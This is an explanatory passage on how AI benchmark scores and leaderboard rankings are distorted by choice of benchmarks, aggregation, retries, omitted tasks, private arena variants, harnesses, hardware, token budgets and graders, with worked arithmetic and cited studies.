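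Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same kind of reversal in published results. They took the 15 most accurate models on MMLU's high-school world history questions and averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from ahead of GPT-3.5 to behind it, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The votes here come from three measurements on one set of questions, not separate benchmarks, but the arithmetic is the same.

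Deciding each pair of models by majority vote keeps other models from affecting the result, but it can produce a circle. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers found circles in 51 subjects by searching through combinations of measurements, so that figure shows where a circle is possible, not how often one occurs. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. Real benchmark results are more orderly than arbitrary votes, and *Beyond Arrow* describes several patterns under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

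An index that combines benchmarks must also set how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in late October, adding FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, dropping three older tests and upgrading three others. Coding, science, knowledge work and general ability now count for 25% each. With these changes, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose weights outsiders can download) grew from 3 points to 12.

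A change this big doesn't mean the new choice of benchmarks is biased. Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, and developers can't easily train on those. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If that is right, the old index probably made the gap look too small.

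### Experiments on the choice of tests

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues at Google, 2021) measured how the choice of tasks changes a ranking. It ranked about 55 language models by their mean score on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, then a standard test of language understanding. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

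Many of these models were variants of one design that differed in details such as the activation function, so their scores were probably close together and easy to reorder. The result is also partly reassuring, because only six of about 55 models could have come first, and no choice of four tasks would have put any of the others there.

Dehghani and colleagues found similar instability in other fields. When they tested 32 image models on 19 tasks, a different model came first on each of three groups of tasks: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tests of a scene's structure. Programs that play Atari games ranked differently by mean score than by median score. A few games dominated the mean, including Atlantis, in which programs score orders of magnitude higher than humans do.

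*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a researcher could improve a method's rank by deliberately choosing the test datasets. The study used 13 datasets and 13 methods for predicting future values, such as tourist numbers or road traffic. Seven were classical statistical methods and six were neural networks. For each method, the researchers searched for the datasets that gave it the best possible rank.

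With four chosen datasets, reportedly the number most studies use, 46% of the methods (six in a group of 13) could come first and 77% (ten) could reach the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to about 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three, but the risk of naming the wrong method as best was about 40% lower than with three.

Methods with uneven results gained the most from selective choice of datasets. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and a selective author could present it as the best method on as many as five datasets. ETS, a classical method, was among the best overall and ranked fairly consistently, except on one dataset where it came 12th.

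The 46% describes what a determined person could do, not how often anyone has done it. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and only one of them has to favor a method for it to count. But Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for random choices too, and an honest researcher who picks four datasets for convenience can also end up with a flattering set. The percentage shouldn't be applied to language models. On SuperGLUE, choosing four tasks could put only about 11% of the models first.

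Even a developer that uses a single benchmark has chosen a mixture of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. A small language model labelled each question by subject, required skill and whether it belongs to a particular culture. On a set with known labels, it got the subject right 87% of the time. Benchmarks with similar aims had different contents. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU but only 25.5% of the questions from Chatbot Arena. The Korean version of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores lower on the Korean test than on the English one may therefore be weaker in Korean or just weaker in those subjects.

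BenchHub tested how the choice of questions affects the scores of 15 open-weight models. It built tests of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, with the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, and with the subject mix of another general benchmark, MixEval. It repeated the process 100 times. Across the four kinds of test, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 points in Korean, and by 7.25 points for the most affected model in Korean.

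These ranges are large compared with many of the gaps in launch tables, but they are changes in a model's own score. If one mixture is harder for every model, all the scores fall and the order can stay the same. Counting the pairs of models that change order is better evidence of an effect on comparisons. Between science questions and questions about art and sports, 31 of the 105 possible pairs (29.5%) changed order.

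BenchHub also shows that models with similar overall scores can differ more within individual subjects. Among pairs of models whose overall English scores were within 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the typical gap within a subject was 4.70. In one example, the team built a test for a legal chatbot from questions that called for legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B came first on it, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B, which led on the general test.

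An average can also hide a model that is the best available for one job. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) studied TabArena, a benchmark of 27 models on 51 datasets. These models make predictions from tables of data rather than write text. The paper calls a model irreplaceable on a dataset if it does significantly better there than every other model. Nine of the 27 were irreplaceable on at least one dataset, though some of them, such as CatBoost, failed on many others. RealMLP, which topped the leaderboard when TabArena appeared, was irreplaceable on none and reached the best level on only two.

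They then added imaginary models to the leaderboard to see which kinds rank well. A model that came sixth on every dataset took first place overall by mean rank, because every real model did badly on enough datasets to average worse than sixth. A model that came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest missed the top ten under four of the five main rules, though few real models are that erratic. A buyer who needs one model for everything should probably accept a ranking that favors consistency, but someone with a single task would do better to look at the results for that task.

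*Lost in Aggregation* also reports that the aggregation rules mean rank, win rate and Elo (a rating borrowed from chess) put the models in nearly the same order on TabArena. Reversals like those in the worked example seem to be uncommon when there are dozens of datasets.

### Why the order often stays the same

Most benchmarks rank models in a fairly similar order. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks with results for at least five of the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

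If scores follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 still disagree about the order of roughly 23% of all pairs of models. That is not far from the 29.5% that BenchHub found between two very different subjects.

Benchmarks are likely to agree less about the latest models, for a reason Epoch AI itself points out. Its data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will put those two in the right order, and such easy comparisons raise the correlation. A buyer usually has to choose between models released a few weeks apart, which are harder to rank.

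Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives all the main benchmarks positive weights, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second component, which is weaker and only borderline significant, separates models that are good at agentic tasks from those that are good at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, dating from 2024 and 2025.

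The large component might exist because a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, or because developers are working on many separate abilities at once, since their customers want all of them. The benchmark scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters for a use that nobody has tested. If developers have to train each ability separately, high scores on 20 benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on a 21st task that developers ignored. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the second explanation.

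*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found a similar structure in larger collections. Eight components explain 90% of the variance for 118 models on 114 benchmarks, and two are enough for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In such data, a few well-chosen benchmarks can predict most of the others. The choice matters most when there is only enough money to run a few.

### Placing models on one scale from incomplete results

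If one general ability explains so much, it should be possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for this at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

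The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a steep slope, scores rise quickly from near zero to near 100% as capability grows.

Suppose model X has taken only an easy test and model Y only a hard one. If model Z took both, its two scores indicate how much harder the hard test is, and X and Y can then be placed on the same scale. Ho and colleagues relied on such overlaps when they fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the scale's zero point and unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5 came out at 2.65 and GPT-4 at 1.60, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 93% and 83%.

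For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain 81% of the variance on average, and for those with more than 25, they explain 71%. The researchers acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's abilities, and the prediction errors show where it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better.

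The method estimates how hard each test is, which corrects for a developer that reports only easy tests but not for one that reports only the tests on which its model does unusually well. In the second case, the selected scores raise the model's estimated capability and place it too high on the scale.

Epoch AI uses the method to build an index that now combines 41 benchmarks, and it acknowledges that developers may have cherry-picked the scores they report. To reduce the effect, it adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, both of which appear regardless of how well the model did. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field.

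### Small sets that keep the ranking

Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tried to find small sets of datasets that rank models the same way as the full collection. They chose datasets by their characteristics, without looking at any model's results on them. One of their methods keeps adding the dataset least like those already in the set. For classifying time series, such as sensor recordings, five of 112 datasets gave a ranking that correlated at 0.95 with the full one. By the same conversion as before, about one pair of models in ten would still be in the wrong order. For recommender systems, careful selection was barely better than random selection.

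*Benchmark^2* (2026) reports that ranking 14 language models on 35% of the questions, chosen for quality, gave almost the same order as ranking them on the full set. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.93, which means that only about three of the 91 pairs of models changed places.

Gusev and Zaytsev looked for a small set of datasets that represents a whole collection, and found that five can reproduce a ranking based on 112. Roque and colleagues looked for sets that favour a particular method, and found that almost half of all forecasting methods can be ranked first on some choice of four datasets. The two results concern different tasks, but they would be compatible even for the same task, because a large collection is likely to contain both kinds of set. The existence of representative sets is therefore no evidence that the set in a launch table is representative.

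Widely used shorter benchmarks preserve the ranking of models fairly well. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) compares three reduced coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Lite, SWE-bench Verified and BigCodeBench-Hard, with the originals. Scores and the gaps between models changed, but the study did not establish that any pair of models had reversed order, and no more pairs changed order than in random subsets of the same size.

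MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU. Its makers selected questions partly by how eight models had answered them. On the MMLU questions they kept, 113 pairs of models outside that group changed order, compared with 46 to 63 pairs in similar sets of questions. Selecting questions by model results therefore roughly doubled the number of reversals, but fewer than 5% of the 2,415 pairs among these 70 models changed order. The study describes this part of its analysis as exploratory.

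Another weakness of short tests is that the questions that help separate models, because some models get them right and others get them wrong, also tend to be the ones where a small change in prompt or format changes the answer. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), which covers multiple-choice tests, therefore recommends checking that a shortened benchmark gives stable results under different setups before relying on it.

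### When the choice matters most

A formula from sampling theory brings most of this evidence together. Take the difference between two models on each of n benchmarks, and let s be the standard deviation of those differences. If someone picks k of the benchmarks at random, the average difference in the resulting table will typically miss the average over all n by about

s × √((n − k)/(k(n − 1))).

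In the worked example, s is 2.42, so the lead shown in a table of three benchmarks is typically off by 1.18 points. A's true lead is 0.125 points, less than a ninth of that error. If A led by 5 points on average and the differences varied just as much across benchmarks, hardly any random table would put B ahead.

Small gaps are common at the top of leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified is about 1.1 points too high, because part of the first-place model's lead usually comes from luck with the particular tasks. The top tier contains 4 to 13 models, depending on how the analysis resamples the tasks. A one-point lead on that leaderboard is therefore a poor reason to prefer one model to another.

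The benchmarks in a table can overlap so much that they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If benchmarks are chosen at random from a large pool, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number chosen, so halving it takes four times as many. But five coding benchmarks chosen together will tend to favour the same models and may provide little more information than two would. Someone who needs a model for both coding and reading scanned documents learns more from one test of each.

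Random choice is an optimistic assumption, because developers choose their headline benchmarks deliberately. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in the release announcements of 2025. If a model beat its rival on only a tenth of them, its developer would still have 23 favourable results to choose from. A large average lead protects the rival much better against an unlucky random selection of benchmarks than against a developer who is looking for exceptions.

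Readers can test a published table by removing one row at a time and recalculating the average. If the order changes, the table supports no more than a tie. They can check an index in a similar way by using its weights. On 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points on the new index from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Gemini 4 Argon had 50. FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15%, so a swing of 7 points on that test alone would bring GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon would need a swing of more than 50 points on the same test to catch up.

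## How settings, omitted tasks and repeated tries change a score

For each score in a launch table, the developer chooses how many tries the model gets, which tasks count, which run to publish and what software the model works with. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models. Removing a row from the table and recalculating the average does not account for them.

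### How many tries count

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any task. With one try per task, it scores 40%. If a task counts as solved when any of five tries succeeds, the model fails only when all five fail, which has a probability of 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so its score rises to 92%. Developers often write this score as pass@5.

The size of the jump depends on how consistent the model is. The three models below all score 40% on one try.

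| A task counts as solved if | 40% chance on every task | 80% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | Always solves 40% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only try succeeds | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Any of five tries succeeds | 92% | 50% | 40% |
| At least three of five succeed | 32% | 47% | 40% |
| All five succeed | 1% | 16% | 40% |

The appropriate rule depends on the use. A programmer whose tests can pick out the working solution benefits from five tries. Someone who asks a legal question usually can't tell which of five answers is right, so the one-try score is closer to what they will get.

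Averaging five tries, unlike counting the best of them, leaves the expected score at 40% and reduces the random error. This is why Anthropic's fifteen tries per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 don't inflate its 52.3% score. Readers therefore need to know how the tries are turned into a score, not just how many there were. Some benchmarks include a retry in their scoring rule. Aider's polyglot test of code editing, for example, allows a model two tries at each exercise. That is fair when comparing models on the same test, but it makes the score look high beside one from a test that allows a single try.

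### Omitted tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. OpenAI disclosed that it had left out 23 tasks because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure, and that counting them as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

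The arithmetic is right, since 54.6% of 477 is 260.4, and 260.4 out of 500 is 52.1%. If GPT-4.1 had instead solved all 23 omitted tasks, it would have scored 56.7%. In general, leaving out k of n tasks creates a range of possible full-set scores k/n wide, here 4.6 points, and the published score is always within that range.

This disclosure is a good example to follow. OpenAI gave the number of missing tasks, the reason they were left out and the worst-case score. An appendix names all 23, so anyone can rescore another model on the same 477. The reason matters as much as the number. Removing a task is reasonable if even the correct solution fails it, because such a task can't measure a model's ability. But if a developer removed tasks after seeing its model fail them, the omission would inflate the score by the same 2.5 points.

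The page's opening list, where most readers will see the 54.6%, doesn't include the note about omitted tasks. The list also gives GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.5 as 26.6 points, but the appendix gives GPT-4.5's score as 38.0%, which makes the lead 16.6 points. Readers can quickly check any claimed improvement by subtracting the two scores.

Leaving out tasks was fairly common at the time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI excludes 16. These omissions matter when two models have close scores. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, which would be between 71.5% and 76.1% on the full set, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks the model solved. A model that scored 73% on all 500 tasks would rank below GPT-5 in a table, even though it might do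 better on the full set.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, but readers can check any benchmark score the same way, by comparing the number of tasks behind it with the number in the published test.

### Error margins, and what they are margins for

A model that solves 70% of 500 tasks, with one try at each, has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 4 points either way. The margin for GPT-4.1's score is 4.5 points, larger than the effect of the omitted tasks. If the errors of two such models were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be about 5.7 points. In practice it is usually smaller, because both models tend to fail the same tasks.

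*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate may be the same for both, but generalized accuracy is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. A margin of error calculated for one therefore doesn't apply to the other.

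Standard sampling theory shows how large the difference can be. Let B be the variance of the model's solve rate from task to task, and W the average variance between tries at the same task. With n tasks and m tries at each, the standard errors are roughly

benchmark accuracy: √(W/(nm))

generalized accuracy: √((B + W/m)/n).

For the model that solves half the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the rest, B = 0.16 and W = 0.08. On 100 tasks with five tries each, the 95% margin is 2.5 points for benchmark accuracy and 8.2 points for generalized accuracy. More tries would shrink the margin for benchmark accuracy towards zero, but the margin for generalized accuracy would not fall below 7.8 points without more tasks.

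Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks. Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for Claude Opus 5, which fairly describes the uncertainty in the model's score on those 66 tasks. The standard error for technical tasks of that kind in general could be as high as 6.1 points, if Opus 5 always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, the claim that A beat B on GPQA Diamond is well supported, but the claim that A is better at science questions like these is not. The formula from the start of this section gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy when each question has one try, but too wide a margin for benchmark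 accuracy.

The NIST researchers recommend generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical technique that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It usually gives narrower margins for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates the variation between questions from the variation between tries at the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin questions, the models' results were more consistent from try to try but varied more from question to question. Extra tries would therefore probably raise the score more on Formal Fallacies.

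A reader who finds a margin of error in a system card should check the number of tasks, the number of tries, and whether the margin describes accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks or generalized accuracy. If the kind of accuracy isn't stated and the margin is much narrower than √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of tasks, it is safest to assume that the margin covers only the benchmark's own tasks. Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the test, which may not resemble a customer's work.

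### Publishing the best of several

A developer near the end of training often has several candidate versions of a model. If it tests ten equally good versions and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above their true level, provided the errors are independent. With a true level of 70% on 500 tasks, the published score would average about 73%, even though nobody altered a result. The usual margin of 4 points would not account for this increase, because it assumes a single test rather than the best of ten.

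The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is

1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

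Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 243 models from 42 providers. In battles they scraped from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, they identified ten private variants from Google and 27 that Meta tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 private variants on the site's leaderboard for images. The site published no scores for variants that developers chose not to release. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, and concluded that only some providers knew they could test this way.

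They then tried it themselves by submitting two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that the copies were identical. One got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so two copies of the same model will often be at least 17 points apart. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that sees several ratings and publishes only the highest can exploit that noise.

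The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates from simulation, about 100 points from testing ten variants (in a summary of findings) and about 50 points from testing 20 (in the main text). They can't both be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 should score at least as high as the best of ten. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

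The table shows the gain from luck alone if all variants are equally good. The last column uses the standard error from the Aya-Vision-8B experiment.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | On a 500-task benchmark at 70% | On the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 points | 21 points |
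| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points | 25 points |

LMArena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible if each variant collects more votes than the Aya copies did. Luck alone therefore adds roughly 10 to 25 points, not 100. A larger gain requires variants that voters actually rate differently, like the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, whose ratings were a little over two standard errors apart.

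After release, fresh votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, as LMArena says. The part that came from real differences stays, and LMArena considers it a benefit because the site has helped the developer find its best model. That is true if "best" means the model that arena visitors prefer. The programmer and blogger Willison thought LMArena's first response had missed the main point, that developers could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the winner.

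Singh and colleagues also objected that, by their estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model rather than people to judge the answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on arena data helps with arena-like prompts, but it doesn't measure the effect on the public ranking. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

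### The Llama 4 case

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, published on 5 April 2025, advertised a rating of 1417 on the arena for Llama 4 Maverick. The same sentence attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

The experimental version ranked second. After complaints, the site published more than 2,000 of that version's battles. They showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version fell to fifth under the site's style correction, which adjusts for length and formatting. The downloadable version came 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025).

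Ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat because many models had similar ratings, as The Decoder notes. But random error can't explain a fall of 30 places. Picking the best of several results isn't needed to explain it, because the rating was for a model that customers could not get.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a different accusation, that the company had trained on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on early problems at the services hosting the model. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun was a senior insider, but he has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama,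 so his account is weaker evidence than the two rankings.

To check whether a score belongs to the model on sale, readers can compare that model's name with the full name in the leaderboard or footnote. Words such as "experimental", "preview" or "custom" are a reason to look for a separate score for the released version.

### The arena's rules now

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to label a rating "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tested ten variants would have avoided the label, although choosing the highest-scoring of ten gives an expected gain from luck of 1.54 standard errors.

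The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drop the threshold. Any model that was anonymous on the site before its release now has a preliminary score until it receives enough fresh votes, though the policy no longer specifies how many are enough. A developer that wants a score published before the model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. The version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already had these provisions.

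Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. Arena still allows several private variants, limited only by the capacity of its systems, and gives the results only to the developer. It now keeps a public list of retired models, as they had requested.

Small leads on the leaderboard are best ignored while a score is marked preliminary. After that, luck in the private tests has little effect on the score, but the developer may still have chosen the variant that voters liked best. Arena sometimes also excludes earlier votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

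### Tools, providers and machines

Epoch AI runs benchmarks itself and reports that, of the choices a tester makes, the harness has the largest effect on scores. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness.

Prompt wording matters much less on simple tests with recent models. Four widely used software libraries run GPQA Diamond with different instructions, and their default temperature settings, which control randomness, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. But the test has only 198 questions, and differences of that size were not statistically significant.

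For open-weight models, the choice of hosting company can matter more than anything else about how the tester reaches the model. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty or truncated answers, or refused requests when traffic was heavy. One host ignored the reasoning effort setting, so low, medium and high gave the same performance. These problems were worse for new models, which people most want to test, than for established ones. Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the errors persisted after three retries. This rule is stricter than the one it uses for its published results, so the experiment shows what can go wrong, not the typical errors in its own scores. The programming interface can also affect a score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

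Evaluators can compare models fairly by giving them all the same harness or by letting each use its best one. A shared harness makes comparison easier but may not suit every model. Using each model's best harness shows what the model can do, but the score then reflects the quality of both the model and the software. The 52% and 37% that Anthropic printed for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came from each developer's own harness, so they are better read as results for two products than for two models. Arena has begun to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. In July 2026, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding leaderboard once with OpenAI's Codex harness and once without it.

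The computer a test runs on can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six settings for memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

Crashes were part of the reason. Infrastructure problems caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limit and 0.5% with no limit. But the extra resources mattered more. Raising the limit to three times the benchmark's recommendation removed most of the crashes without changing the score significantly, since the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistical task, some models start by installing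 a large set of data-science packages, which makes a small machine run out of memory but works on a big one. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed on either. Tightening the limit therefore favours economical models over those that use whatever is available, and loosening it does the reverse.

On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. By that standard, many coding leaderboards have no clear leader. Even a lead of 8 points can come from a difference in harness.

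### Token budgets and effort

Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and most let the user choose how much. A model that runs out of tokens before it finishes gets no credit for the partial work. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, so it had to exclude hosts with lower limits. If a limit cuts off a tenth of a model's answers, and 80% of those would have been right, the limit alone lowers the model's score by 8 points.

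Using a higher budget is legitimate, but it costs more, and customers may not pay for it. The most informative disclosure gives the effort level along with the tokens used or the cost. OpenAI did some of this for GPT-5. It labelled the effort levels in its SWE-bench chart and reported that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens than o3, an earlier model, at high effort.

Leaderboards increasingly put the effort level in the model's name, and it is worth checking. Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to its web-development leaderboard at maximum effort, to its text leaderboard at high effort and to its search leaderboard at medium effort. Someone who saw the model do better in web development than in search could easily think the subject explained the whole difference, when part of it came from the effort setting.

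### Graders

A short program can grade a multiple-choice test by looking for a letter in a fixed format. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that Llama 4 Scout's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 36 to 43, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. The gap between the two models shrank from 13 points to 7, although neither model had changed.

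OpenAI's appendix for GPT-4.1 has two similar cases. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation, GPT-4.1 leads the older GPT-4o by 10.5 points with the default grader. When another model, o3-mini, grades the answers, both score higher and the lead is 6.3 points. The announcement's opening list uses the larger lead. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI notes that using a model to extract the answers, instead of the older method, raises GPT-4o's score from about 46% to 54% and makes almost no difference to GPT-4.1's. The table lists GPT-4o at 46.0%, apparently from the older method. With 54%, GPT-4.1's lead would be about 12 points instead of 20.

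In both cases, readers can make the correction because OpenAI published the second figure. When a card gives only one figure, readers should at least check that the same grader scored both models, and be wary of large gains over an old model that tends to phrase its answers differently.

### Which rivals, and which of their scores

When a developer compares its model with a competitor's, it also chooses which of the competitor's scores to use. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Chan described how Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4, using scores from OpenAI's March 2023 announcement. Those scores were a year old at the time of the comparison, and OpenAI was already offering GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that others had reported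 higher scores for GPT-4. Chan thought that using the published figures was not unreasonable, and that Claude 3 Opus was probably slightly better in use.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU using a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and compared this with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other scores came from a different one.

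A developer can also limit its comparisons to one category of model. Meta announced that Llama 4 Behemoth, a model still in training, outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* adds that it trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta did describe Behemoth elsewhere in the announcement as state of the art "for non-reasoning models". Comparing similar models is a sensible way to judge a training method, but a customer choosing a model for mathematics has no reason to consider only non-reasoning models.

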